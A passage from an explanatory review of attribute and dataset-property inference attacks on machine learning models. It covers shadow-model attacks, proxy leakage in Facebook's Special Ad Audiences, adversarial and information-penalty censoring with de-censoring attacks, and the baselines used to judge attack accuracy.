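An organisation may also delete an attribute to prevent dataset property inference, such as an attacker learning the share of women among its customers. Early attacks required access to the model's parameters. *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko, 2020) presents an attack that needs only the model's predictions, and tests whether deleting the attribute before training prevents it.

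They imagined two banks that train a model on their pooled records to detect money laundering. The banks use secure multi-party computation, which lets each bank query the finished model without seeing the other's records. One bank follows the rules but is curious about the other's customers. The cryptography does not stop that bank from learning about them through the model, because it protects the records but does not limit what the model's answers reveal.

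Zhang and colleagues sketched why a model might reveal an attribute *A* that it never received and that has nothing to do with the task label *Y*. Let *Z* be a hidden factor, and suppose that

*X* = *h*(*Z*, *A*) and *Y* = *g*(*Z*)

so that the attribute affects the features *X* but not the label. In their example, the model predicts education (*Y*) from income (*X*). Education depends only on skill (*Z*), while income depends on skill and also, through occupation, on gender (*A*). The model learns the probability of each education level given income, and that probability depends on how gender affects income.

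A simple example shows the leak. Suppose skill is 0 or 1 with equal frequency for both genders, educated people are exactly those with skill 1, and income equals skill plus a premium of 1 for men. Everyone with an income of 1 is then either an educated woman or an uneducated man. The share of them who are educated equals the share of women in the training data, so if two thirds of the people in the data are women, two thirds of those with an income of 1 are educated. A well-trained model that predicts education from income will therefore reveal the share of women in its training data as the probability that someone with an income of 1 is educated.

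Real models don't reveal the answer so directly, so the attacker has to learn what to look for. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the attacker uses auxiliary data to train 100 shadow models, imitations of the target model. Half are trained on data in which, say, most people are women, and half on data in which most are men. The attacker runs the same set of up to 1,000 records through every shadow model and joins each model's predicted probabilities into one list. The attacker then trains a second classifier to predict from these lists which kind of data a model was trained on. Finally, the attacker runs the same records through the target model and feeds the resulting list to that classifier.

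In the main test, the attacker had to say whether the other party's data had a 33:67 or a 67:33 split, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the attack's accuracy in percent for target models trained with and without the attribute. When the target model was trained without the attribute, the shadow models and the attacker's queries also left it out.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Attribute | With the attribute | Without it |
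|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | Education level | Income | 98 | 96 |
| Adult | Education level | Gender | 83 | 81 |
| Health | Hospital stay | Number of medical claims | 75 | 71 |
| Health | Hospital stay | Gender | 61 | 59 |
| Crime (US communities) | Crime rate | Income | 78 | 60 |
| Crime | Crime rate | Share of people divorced | 61 | 59 |
| Amazon | Good or bad reviews | Product type | 86 | 72 |

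Deletion made almost no difference for either attribute in the Adult data. In the Crime data, it reduced the attack's advantage over guessing for income from 28 percentage points to 10. The results of 59% are weak evidence of any leak, because the paper describes 100 test datasets, and pure guessing on that many would score 59% or better about 4% of the time.

The attacker also had a generous amount of data in the Adult and Health tests, with 10,000 auxiliary records in addition to the 2,000 that each party contributed to the model. The attack was less accurate when Zhang and colleagues allowed only 4,000 auxiliary records. But it can reveal more than which group is larger. On the Adult data without gender, it picked the right split from five options (10:90, 30:70, 50:50, 70:30 and 90:10) 44% to 59% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

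To find out what drives the leak, the researchers invented an attribute and altered the Adult and Health data so that the attribute was associated with chosen columns. When it was associated with the task label, attacks on models trained without it were right 84% to 100% of the time. When it was associated with some of the features but not with the label, accuracy fell to between 41% and 57%, or about chance. The causal sketch describes this second case, so it shows that a leak can happen but not that it usually will. The one exception came when the researchers cut the training features to three. The attack on logistic regression, a simple linear model, was then right 72% to 75% of the time without the attribute, because the few features associated with it made up more of what the model learned from.

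Gender in the Adult data doesn't fit this pattern. Zhang and colleagues class it as uncorrelated with education, yet the attack inferred the gender split 81% of the time from a model trained without gender. One possible reason is that gender is associated with five of the eleven other features, whereas the invented attribute was associated with only one. Gender and education may also not be fully independent, even if their measured correlation is low. A company therefore can't assume that deleting an attribute will hide the make-up of its data just because the attribute looks irrelevant to the task.

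*Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) extends the attack to language models. It describes two ways to estimate a property of the fine-tuning data, such as the gender balance in a set of medical texts. In one, the attacker has the model generate many samples and counts how often the property appears in them. In the other, the attacker trains shadow models to learn how the frequencies of certain words vary with the property. Differential privacy does not prevent this kind of leak, because it protects individual records and not the make-up of the whole dataset.

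### Facebook's Special Ad Audiences

Facebook made this kind of deletion in a working product. Its Lookalike Audiences tool took an advertiser's list of people, such as existing customers, and found other users who resembled them. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued the company over discrimination in housing ads. Under a settlement a year later, the version of the tool for housing, credit and job ads had to ignore age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, ZIP code and the "interested in" field. Facebook called this version Special Ad Audiences.

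Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave Lookalike Audiences and Special Ad Audiences the same lists of people, drawn from public voter records that state each voter's gender and age. They then ran the same ad for Google search to each resulting audience. When the list contained 10,000 women, 96.1% of the people who received the ad were women with Lookalike Audiences, and 91.2% were with Special Ad Audiences. When the list contained men, the recipients were over 99% and over 95% men, respectively. The recipients' ages also reflected the lists, averaging 21.9 for lists of people aged 18 to 24 and between 57 and 63, depending on the tool, for lists of people over 65.

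Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers measured race indirectly. They used Facebook's ad interface to estimate how many people in North Carolina an audience could reach, then excluded a list of 900,000 voters of known race and noted how far the estimate fell. The drop showed how much of the list was in the audience. The table gives the results in percent.

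| Advertiser's list | Tool | Black voters in the audience | White voters in the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0 | 16.0 |
| 10,000 Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3 | 12.3 |
| 10,000 white voters | Lookalike | 16.9 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 white voters | Special Ad | 10.4 | 35.8 |

The racial skew did not shrink in this test. With the list of Black voters, Black people were 3.8 times as likely as white people to be in the Lookalike audience and 5.1 times as likely to be in the Special Ad audience. When Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the procedure with 20 new lists for each race, the skew was slightly smaller in the Special Ad audiences. They call the race results suggestive, because most people in these audiences were not on any voter list and their race is unknown. The settlement's list of banned fields did not mention race, but it included ZIP code, a proxy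 for race. Removing ZIP code was evidently not enough to eliminate the skew.

The researchers also acted as an employer, Facebook itself, looking for people similar to its current staff. They generated over 12 million possible fb.com email addresses and built a Special Ad audience from the roughly 11,000 that Facebook matched to users. When they ran a job ad to this audience, 88% of deliveries went to men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 received 48% of deliveries, compared with 15% for the phone-number audience.

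Some of the skew in such figures arises later, when Facebook decides who in an audience sees an ad. Ads for supermarket jobs and for jobs in artificial intelligence targeted the same balanced audience, but 72% of the people shown the supermarket ads were women and 66% of those shown the artificial intelligence ads were men. This skew in delivery doesn't explain the similarity between the two tools, because that comparison used the same ad for both.

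Sapiezynski and colleagues thought this result was to be expected when an algorithm has many other inputs correlated with the deleted ones, and they did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement. They also criticised a rule that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in August 2019. It would have allowed a company to defend its model against a discrimination claim by showing, among other things, that the inputs did not rely materially on "substitutes or close proxies" for protected groups. Five features that each match an attribute 70% of the time might all pass such a test, but together they would recover it for five people in six.

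The product lasted about three years. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, and announced a settlement the same day. The complaint alleged that the tool's algorithm considered protected characteristics, including race and sex. It treated Lookalike and Special Ad Audiences as one tool, so it is unclear whether the government believed that the deletion had been incomplete or that proxies had made it ineffective. Because the case settled, no trial resolved the question. Meta had to stop using the tool for housing ads by the end of the year, and it chose to retire it for job and credit ads too (Austin, 2022, *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness*). Advertisers could no longer create these audiences in Meta's ad manager from 25 August, and Meta planned to pause the remaining ads that used them from 12 October (Cormican, 2022, *Updating Special Ad Audiences for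 housing, employment, credit advertisers*).

Under the same settlement, Meta built a system that measures the attributes in order to correct for them. It compares the people who see an ad with those who were eligible to see it, using the formula

variance = ½ Σ |share of eligible audience − share of actual audience|

where the sum runs over the groups. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but an ad goes to 40% men and 60% women, the variance is 0.1. When it is too high, the system adjusts the advertiser's bids to reach more of the under-served group. Gender comes from what users report. Meta estimates race from surname and ZIP code, so it now uses one of the proxies that the 2019 settlement had banned from its audience tool.

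Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the new system by running pairs of identical ads, one with the correction and one without. The correction reduced the variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so fewer people saw the ad for the same budget. They also tried splitting an ad's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost.

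## Does training a model to hide the attribute work?

In censoring, the developer penalises the encoder when the sensitive attribute can be predicted from its representation *z*, whichever features are responsible. Unlike deletion, this does not require the developer to find the proxies.

### Training against an adversary

The older form is the contest described earlier between the encoder and an adversary, here called *D*. Song and Shmatikov write the objective as

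min over *E* and *C*, max over *D*, of the average of γ log *p*(*s* | *z*) − log *p*(*y* | *z*)

In the face example, *p*(*s* | *z*) is the probability the adversary gives to the correct race, and *p*(*y* | *z*) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct gender. Training adjusts the adversary to raise *p*(*s* | *z*), the classifier to raise *p*(*y* | *z*), and the encoder to lower *p*(*s* | *z*) while raising *p*(*y* | *z*). The constant γ sets how much hiding race counts relative to predicting gender. A common shortcut, gradient reversal, updates all three networks in one pass by flipping the sign of the gradient that flows from the adversary back to the encoder.

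Ideally *z* would be independent of *s*, so that even the best attacker could only guess. Testing for independence would mean comparing the full distribution of *z* across races, but training only tests whether one adversary succeeds. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) point out in *Fair Normalizing Flows* that the adversary's accuracy is a lower bound on the leak, since another network might do better. Training can therefore reduce this adversary's accuracy without reducing the leak.

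Adversarial training can fail to hide an attribute even when a perfect solution exists. One experiment used two groups of points in a plane. Flipping the signs of both coordinates for one group makes the groups indistinguishable and leaves the task label easy to predict. Over 100 training runs, adversarial training rarely found a representation that hid the group.

### Penalising information

The other form has no adversary. It maximises

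*I*(*z*, *y*) − β *I*(*z*, *x*) − λ *I*(*z*, *s*)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. The first term rewards keeping information about gender. The second penalises keeping anything about the photograph, and the third penalises keeping information about race in particular.

The third term is also too hard to compute directly, so developers replace it with a bound. Because the encoder computes *z* from the photograph alone,

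*I*(*z*, *s*) = *I*(*z*, *x*) − *I*(*z*, *x* | *s*)

The last term is how much *z* reveals about the photograph to someone who already knows the person's race. A developer can therefore reduce the leak by making *z* less informative about the photograph overall, but more informative about everything in it other than race. To make *z* less informative overall, the encoder outputs a range of values for each photograph and draws *z* from it at random, and a penalty pulls the ranges for different photographs together. To make *z* more informative about everything other than race, a decoder learns to rebuild the photograph from *z* and the race label. Since the decoder already has the race label, storing race in *z* does not help it rebuild the photograph.

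### What censoring hid and what it cost

Song and Shmatikov tested both methods with a new attack model of the same design as the adversary. Following earlier papers, they used the same strengths for every dataset (γ = 1, β = 0.01, λ = 0.0001). The table gives accuracies in percent, with "adv." for the adversarial method and "info." for the information penalty. They did not report information penalty results for the two text datasets.

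| Dataset | Task, uncensored | Attack, uncensored | Task, adv. | Attack, adv. | Task, info. | Attack, info. | Attribute, majority guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 84.33 | 32.52 | 80.16 | 32.00 | 82.63 | 26.60 | 16.00 |
| UTKFace | 90.38 | 62.18 | 90.15 | 53.28 | 88.15 | 53.30 | 42.52 |
| FaceScrub | 98.77 | 33.65 | 97.90 | 30.23 | 97.66 | 10.61 | 1.42 |
| Places365 | 91.41 | 31.03 | 90.84 | 12.56 | 89.82 | 2.29 | 1.37 |
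| Twitter | 76.22 | 38.46 | 57.97 | 34.27 | – | – | 6.93 |
| Yelp | 57.81 | 33.09 | 56.79 | 27.32 | – | – | 15.88 |
| PIPA | 77.34 | 87.95 | 52.02 | 69.96 | 29.64 | 82.02 | 68.50 |

Training the model to hide the attribute clearly failed on Twitter. Accuracy at predicting an author's age fell from 76.22% to 57.97%, yet the attack still identified the author 34.27% of the time. On the medical records, adversarial censoring lowered task accuracy by four points and the attack's accuracy by only half a point. The information penalty ruined face recognition on PIPA and still left a substantial leak.

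Song and Shmatikov conclude that censored models "either fail to learn their specified tasks, or still leak sensitive information". The Places365 result does not fit that summary well. The information penalty cut the attack's accuracy from 31.03% to 2.29%, close to the reported baseline of 1.37%, and lowered task accuracy by 1.6 points. If the true baseline is nearer 0.27%, as suggested earlier, the attack was still about eight times as accurate as guessing, but it was wrong almost 98% of the time. On UTKFace, adversarial censoring removed nearly half of the attack's advantage over guessing race and barely reduced the accuracy of the gender predictions.

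The information penalty probably worked best on Places365 because the task needs little information. Telling indoor from outdoor scenes takes one bit, so the encoder can discard most of the picture. Recognising 2,000 people in PIPA takes about eleven bits, and the same penalty destroyed the model's ability to do it. This doesn't explain everything, since predicting gender also takes one bit, yet the UTKFace model still leaked race.

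### A fresh attacker beats the training adversary

An adversary's accuracy can badly mislead a developer who trains against it and uses that accuracy to judge whether censoring has worked, as Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained networks on tweets to predict either whether the emojis removed from a tweet were positive or negative, or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. The adversary tried to predict the author's race, gender or age. Every dataset was balanced, so guessing would be right half the time.

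For race and the emoji task, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% and stayed there, reaching 49.0% after 50 rounds of training, so the encoder appeared to hide race completely. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network of the same design on the same tweets. It predicted race with 56.0% accuracy, and with 59.7% accuracy on 166,000 tweets not used in the censoring. The same thing happened in every pairing they tried, as the table shows in percent.

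| Task | Attribute | Attack, uncensored | Attack, censored | Task, uncensored | Task, censored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 | 64.7 |
| Mention of a user | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Mention of a user | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| Mention of a user | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 | 72.5 |

Censoring removed well over half of the race leak in the first row but only about a sixth of the gender leak. The adversary's accuracy was near 50% in all four cases.

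The likely reason is that the adversary must keep up with an encoder that changes at every step, while an attacker has time to train properly on the finished encoder, which no longer changes. Rare words may also contribute. Tweets for which the attacks consistently identified the writer's race contained rarer words than tweets on which the attacks disagreed. Elazar and Goldberg suspected that such words appeared too seldom for training to remove the information they carried about race.

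The attacker in an evaluation should be at least as capable as the adversary in training. Song and Shmatikov got much higher attack accuracy than an earlier censoring paper because that paper had tested its defence with logistic regression, a weaker model than the adversary used in training. Even a weak attack is sometimes enough to reveal leakage. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that logistic regression recovered considerable information about the attributes that adversarial training was meant to suppress.

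An evaluation can also overstate a leak. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, reran the gender and age experiments in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). On new authors from the original collection, attacks on the censored models were right 53% to 54% of the time, but on other collections of tweets, blogs, reviews and social media posts, accuracy was mostly close to 50%. Attacks on the uncensored models did not transfer either. For age, accuracy fell from 67.86% on the original collection to 50.63% on blogs.

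These attacks had evidently learned patterns peculiar to one collection, so the results for gender and age are weak evidence of a leak that would matter elsewhere. An attacker with auxiliary data from the same source could still exploit the leak. Barrett and her co-authors did not retest race, where the leak was larger, but the race labels came from a model that used the words in the tweets, which gave the attacker an advantage.

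### De-censoring

Song and Shmatikov also designed an attack specifically for censored representations. In the face example, the attacker first trains an ordinary, uncensored network on the auxiliary faces to predict race. Each auxiliary face then has two representations, a censored one from the target encoder and an uncensored one from the attacker's own network. The attacker trains a small network *T* to turn the first into the second by minimising

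‖*T*(*z*) − *z*ₐᵤₓ‖²

where *z*ₐᵤₓ is the uncensored representation. The attack model learns to predict race from *T*(*z*). Given a stranger's censored representation, the attacker applies *T* and then the attack model.

De-censoring makes the information about race that remains in *z* easier to find, but it can't create any, because *T*'s only input is *z*. A race label gives the attacker one fact about each auxiliary face, while *z*ₐᵤₓ gives a list of numbers that a network has already arranged by race. The table shows the attack's accuracy in percent before and after de-censoring.

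| Dataset | Adv., before | Adv., after | Info., before | Info., after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 32.00 | 32.55 | 26.60 | 27.05 |
| UTKFace | 53.28 | 59.38 | 53.30 | 54.31 |
| FaceScrub | 30.23 | 40.37 | 10.61 | 16.40 |
| Places365 | 12.56 | 19.71 | 2.29 | 3.10 |
| Twitter | 34.27 | 36.55 | – | – |
| Yelp | 27.32 | 31.36 | – | – |

On UTKFace, de-censoring recovered most of the information that adversarial censoring had seemed to hide. It recovered much less when the information penalty was used instead. On Places365, censoring still came close to hiding the attribute, even after de-censoring.

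Song and Shmatikov report that de-censoring raised accuracy on FaceScrub by 12.24 points, to 40.37%. That implies a starting accuracy of about 28%, but they list 30.23% in their main results, so the gain may be about 10 points. The final accuracy is also higher than the 33.65% that the ordinary attack achieved on the uncensored model. De-censoring may simply be a better attack on any representation, and they do not report trying it on uncensored ones.

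Zheng and Li (2022) did make that comparison in *InfoCensor*, on versions of three of the same datasets. They ran each attack with eight training settings and kept the best result. De-censoring added at most 1.8 points on uncensored models and at most 3.4 points on adversarially censored ones. On their data, a well-tuned ordinary attack found most of what de-censoring could find.

### Why stronger censoring often did not help

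Strengthening the censoring by raising γ does not reliably reduce leakage. When Song and Shmatikov did this on FaceScrub and Twitter, the models got worse at their tasks, while the attack's accuracy fell little or not at all. On UTKFace and Yelp, the attack became more accurate. Song and Shmatikov suggest that the simulated adversary may dominate the optimisation and make stronger censoring counterproductive.

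An encoder could learn to fool the adversary without removing the attribute, because the objective rewards wrong predictions by the adversary rather than uncertain ones. Suppose an attribute has two values and the encoder changes so that the adversary always picks the wrong one. The adversary's accuracy is then zero, but anyone who reverses its answers gets the attribute right every time. The encoder could keep this up throughout training by repeatedly swapping how it represents the two values. Some later methods therefore train the encoder to make the adversary's prediction as uncertain as possible.

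Elazar and Goldberg also tried larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once. With five adversaries, the attack's accuracy on race fell from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with two it rose to 57.4%, and with ten the network could not learn its main task. In a harder test, they strongly associated race with sentiment in the training data. The attack's accuracy was then 60.6% with one standard adversary and higher with most of the stronger versions, reaching up to 70.8%. Five adversaries again gave the lowest accuracy, 58.6%.

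Raising β, the weight on the general information penalty, made attacks less accurate but could stop a model from learning its task. Raising λ, the weight on the sensitive attribute itself, stopped the medical, UTKFace and FaceScrub models from learning their tasks without making attacks less accurate. This is because a larger λ also puts more weight on the term in the bound for rebuilding the input. Song and Shmatikov found that this term came to dominate, so the representation *z* kept a great deal of information about the input *x*. The general penalty seems to have hidden more than the one aimed at the attribute.

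### Censoring one layer leaves the others

These results all concern attackers who see only the last layer's output. An attacker who has the whole model can re-purpose any layer. Song and Shmatikov therefore censored each of the five layers of the FaceScrub gender classifier in turn and measured how much each censored model helped an attacker learn to identify people.

The table shows, in percentage points, the change in gender accuracy and the attacker's best gain from any layer, compared with training from scratch. Layers 1 to 3 are convolutional.

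| Censored layer | Task, γ = 0.5 | Best gain | Task, γ = 0.75 | Best gain | Task, γ = 1 | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.66 | 0.46 | −4.48 | −1.51 | −45.25 | −2.75 |
| 2 | −2.87 | 0.95 | −6.02 | 0.44 | −20.30 | −3.28 |
| 3 | −0.64 | 1.49 | −1.90 | 1.88 | −45.20 | −2.13 |
| 4 | −0.16 | 6.73 | 0.01 | 5.11 | −0.52 | 5.83 |
| 5 (last) | 0.05 | 7.42 | −0.74 | 7.18 | −0.86 | 5.59 |

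Censoring the last layer barely hurt the model's performance, but it gave almost no protection because the attacker could use an earlier layer. The penalty only requires identity to be hard to infer from the censored layer, so earlier layers can still compute the same facial features. Song and Shmatikov compared the censored and uncensored models using CKA and found that their lower layers were very similar.

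Moderate censoring of the third layer worked fairly well. It lowered task accuracy by 0.64 points and reduced the attacker's best gain to 1.49 points. But there was little room for error, since censoring the same layer at γ = 1 left the gender classifier no better than guessing. Song and Shmatikov ran this experiment on only one dataset, so the right layer and strength for another model are unknown. A developer would also have to repeat the work for every attribute, and censoring one attribute can increase the leakage of others.

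### Adding noise

*10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) offers a theoretical reason why ordinary networks are hard to censor. If every layer turns different inputs into different outputs, the representation *z* identifies the input *x* exactly. It then contains as much information about the sensitive attribute *s* as *x* does (*I*(*z*, *s*) = *I*(*x*, *s*)), however long training lasts. Suppose *z* is a single number, 0.8 for women of one race and 0.8001 for women of another. An attack model might easily miss the difference, even though it fully separates the two groups.

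Rounding to two decimal places would erase that difference, and random noise would hide it, so the theorem does not cover networks that add noise or compute at low precision. It also does not cover networks that use ReLU, a common operation that turns every negative number into zero. The theorem needs a stronger assumption than the paper states, because a layer can discard a feature by giving it a weight of zero. Cerrato and his co-authors then ran about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 runs of automated attack-building software, across eight methods and six datasets. They concluded that methods without noise or reduced precision have serious trouble removing sensitive information.

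InfoCensor, Zheng and Li's own defence, adds noise to every representation, in training and in use, and directly penalises an estimate of *I*(*z*, *s*). On UTKFace, with age as the task, the better of their two attacks inferred race with 68.4% accuracy from an uncensored model, 64.0% after adversarial censoring and 49.2% after InfoCensor. Task accuracy was 54.1% both without censoring and with InfoCensor. On tweets by 22 authors, InfoCensor lowered the accuracy of identifying the author from 47.1% to 26.6%, while task accuracy fell by about two points.

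They also proved a limit on every possible attacker. For an attribute with two equally common values, and with *I* in bits,

accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + √(1 − (1 − *I*(*z*, *s*))²))

For an attribute with two values, the limit on an attacker's accuracy is 50% if *z* carries no information about the attribute, and 57% if it carries a hundredth of a bit. The limit is looser for attributes with more values. With 22 equally common authors, it allows 22% accuracy even when *z* carries no information. The limit also depends on *I*(*z*, *s*), which had to be estimated. An attacker who receives several encodings of the same photograph might also average out some of the noise.

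### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, report one of the largest reductions in leakage. They trained a model to predict visible attributes of celebrities, such as smiling, while hiding which of about 10,000 people was in the picture. Their method focuses on making each person hard to distinguish from the 16 most similar people, rather than making the adversary equally unsure about everyone. Identification fell from 75.1% to below 1%, while task accuracy fell from 91% to 90%. An attack model with about twice the capacity of the one used in training identified 0.9% of faces, compared with 0.7% for one of normal capacity.

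Even 0.7% is many times the rate for random guessing among 10,000 people, but a small fraction of the original leak. Klein and Nabi accept that no such test can guarantee safety against an unseen attacker. They did not report a de-censoring attack.

Their other privacy test shows why the baseline matters. The task was to sort pictures into 20 broad classes while hiding which of 100 narrower classes each belonged to. The attack identified the narrow class 16% of the time, and they give 1% as the ideal. But each broad class contains five narrow ones, so anyone who knows the broad class can guess the narrow one correctly a fifth of the time. The model got the broad class right 82% of the time, so guessing from its predictions would identify the narrow class 16.4% of the time. The attack therefore did no better than guessing from the model's broad-class predictions.

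In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) retrained several censoring methods on the same network, with smiling as the task and gender as the attribute. As a baseline, an attacker who knew only whether the person was smiling could get gender right 58.0% of the time. The attack on the network reached 56.9% with no protection, 57.0% with a method that maximises the adversary's uncertainty, and 54.8% with their own method, which combines noise, an adversary and concept erasure repeated during training.

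They read the last figure as showing that *z* reveals no more than the task prediction, but it may instead show that the attack was weak. Anyone with *z* and the classifier can predict whether the person is smiling and infer gender from that. In their test, this inference was right 57.4% of the time, and a good attack on *z* should do at least as well. They also tried a larger attack model with ten times as much training, but it did worse still against their method, at 53.5%. The ordinary attack did equally well when they turned off all the privacy terms in their system, so the noisy, compressed encoding may have removed most of the leakage, if there was much to remove.

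The result for gradient reversal is more convincing, because a weak attack can miss a leak but is unlikely to show a large one that isn't there. Gender inference rose from 56.9% without protection to 70.6% with gradient reversal. In a test on speech, the attack tried to infer which of ten groups of similar-sounding speakers a recording came from, and its accuracy rose from 23.3% to 28.3%. A developer who adopted the method without testing it could have made the leak worse.

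### A limit on every attacker

Balunović and his co-authors tried to avoid relying on sample attacks altogether. Their encoder is a normalizing flow, a network that can run backwards and recover its input exactly. That makes it possible to calculate how likely each value of *z* is for each group. The best possible attacker picks whichever group makes the observed *z* more likely, and for two equally common groups is right with probability

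(1 + Δ) ÷ 2

where Δ measures how far apart the two groups' distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. If training reduces Δ to 0.1, no attacker can exceed 55%, however large the network or the auxiliary dataset.

The encoding can hide the attribute even though it is reversible, because each group has its own encoder. The same *z* could have come from one person through the first encoder or a different person through the second, and an attacker can't tell which. But the data holder must know the attribute of every record to choose the encoder. This may work for a bank releasing a table of customers, but not for a phone app encoding a new face whose race nobody has labelled. The guarantee also depends on how well the data holder can estimate how common each kind of record is within each group. Balunović and his co-authors found that their limits held in tests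 on tables of the kind used for loans and insurance, where these frequencies are much easier to estimate than for photographs.

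## How much of the leakage is unavoidable?

### When a correct guess is not a leak

Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, use an example to show how attack accuracy can mislead. Suppose that 98% of construction workers are men, and that an attacker infers the sex of construction workers in an anonymised dataset with 98% accuracy. This looks like a serious breach against a baseline of 50%, but the attacker has learned nothing about any particular worker. Guessing that every construction worker is male would be about as accurate, and requires no data about the individual workers.

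The same objection has undermined claims about real attacks. In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues attacked a model that recommends doses of the drug warfarin. They wanted to infer a genetic marker of the patients it was trained on. The attack's precision was 22% better than a guess based on how common each marker is, but only 3% better than when the researchers ran the same attack on patients who were not in the training data. Francis and Wagner conclude that the original paper misjudged the risk.

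There was a similar dispute over the 2010 US census. In 2021 the Census Bureau reported that an attacker could use its published tables to infer people's race and ethnicity from their age, sex and census block. A year later, Francis showed that always guessing the block's majority group worked even better. This baseline accounted for most of the apparent leak. But the Bureau's revised analysis in 2023, which focused on people outside their block's majority, found that an attacker could still infer race and ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population, or roughly 900,000 people.

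### What access to a model adds

Jayaraman and Evans compared attackers who have access to a model with an attacker who has none. All of them have the same auxiliary data and know everything in a person's record except the sensitive attribute. The attacker without access imputes the attribute by training a separate network on the auxiliary data to predict it from the rest of the record, then guessing the most probable value. If the other attackers do better, the difference is due to the model.

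The researchers built two datasets for these tests. Texas-100X contains 925,128 records from 441 hospitals, and the target model predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. Census19 contains 1,676,013 US census records from 2019, and the target model predicts whether a person earns more than $90,000 a year. The experiments measure how much, if any, of an attack's success is due to the model. They do not test the effect of removing the sensitive attribute, because each target model trained on 50,000 records that included it.

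The black-box attacker fills in the missing attribute with a guess such as "Hispanic", submits the record to the model, and records how confident the model is in the procedure the patient actually had. The attacker treats high confidence as evidence that the patient is Hispanic. The white-box attacker uses the auxiliary data to find the ten neurons whose outputs correlate most strongly with the attribute and scores each person by a weighted average of those outputs. Either attacker can also combine their score with the imputation estimate.

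In the hospital test mentioned earlier, the attackers picked the 100 patients out of 10,000 most likely to be Hispanic. In the census data, they picked the 100 people most likely to be Asian. The table shows the percentage of correct picks for three sizes of auxiliary dataset and adds imputation to the comparison. Random picks would be right about 28% of the time in the hospital data and 6% in the census data.

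| Attack | Hospital, 5,000 records | Hospital, 500 | Hospital, 50 | Census, 5,000 records | Census, 500 | Census, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no model | 62 | 39 | 24 | 91 | 25 | 55 |
| Black-box alone | 28 | 28 | 28 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Black-box with imputation | 60 | 42 | 33 | 89 | 27 | 60 |
| White-box alone | 49 | 52 | 47 | 85 | 82 | 67 |
| White-box with imputation | 64 | 51 | 50 | 87 | 85 | 73 |

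With 5,000 auxiliary records, access to the model made no clear difference. The black-box attack on its own was no better than picking at random. With 50 or 500 records, the white-box attacker did much better than imputation, because the model had learned from 50,000 records how the sensitive attribute relates to the others.

Poor imputation may explain part of that gap. In the census data, imputation was right 55% of the time with 50 records but only 25% with 500, and a good method should not get worse with more data. In the hospital data, imputation from 50 records did worse than picking at random. A simpler statistical method might have been more accurate with so few records, which would reduce the white-box attacker's lead.

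Jayaraman and Evans conclude that black-box attacks rarely reveal anything that imputation does not, but their results contain some exceptions. In the hospital data, multiplying the black-box score by the imputation score was right for 47% of picks with 500 auxiliary records, compared with 39% for imputation alone. With 50 records, it was right for 35%, compared with 24%. Both gaps exceed the error margins. When the attackers had to infer the gender of every person in the census data, combining imputation with the model's confidence raised accuracy from 59% to 64%, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. In the three other tests of this kind, the model added only one or two points.

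A small average gain can also hide a larger loss of privacy for a few people. With 5,000 auxiliary records, about 76 hospital patients had a white-box score above 0.9 even though imputation put their chance of being Hispanic at 30% or less. About half of them were Hispanic. An attacker without the model would have passed over these patients.

When Jayaraman and Evans removed about 39 of those Hispanic patients from the training data and retrained the model, 23 of them were still exposed, as were 11 others who had not been exposed before. Training with differential privacy did not weaken the white-box attack either. Both results suggest that the attack exploits patterns in the population rather than information the model memorized about particular patients.

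Some researchers consider inferences of this kind ordinary science, since an attacker could make them even about a patient who had refused to take part. Jayaraman and Evans accept this when the patterns are already public, but otherwise releasing the model gives attackers new knowledge to use against anyone whose other details they know. This defence is even weaker for a representation of a new face, because the encoder computes it from that person's own photograph.

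Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (*Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, 2025) object that imputation rivals attacks on the model only when the attacker's auxiliary data closely matches the training data. In their test on Adult census data, 52% of people in the training set had the sensitive value. When only 10% or 20% of people in the auxiliary data had it, imputation did worse than a black-box attack that needs no auxiliary data. Jayaraman and Evans had found a milder version of this effect. When the auxiliary data was 5,000 records from small hospitals, where fewer patients are Hispanic, 44% of imputation's picks were correct instead of 62%, compared with 49% for the white-box attack alone.

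A mismatch as large as 10% against 52% is a severe test, and an attacker could often correct it using published statistics. Kabir and colleagues argue more persuasively that some groups are much easier to attack than others. The attacker can find these groups by submitting each record several times with different values of the attribute, because the model's confidence tends to change more in groups where the attribute is strongly associated with the task label.

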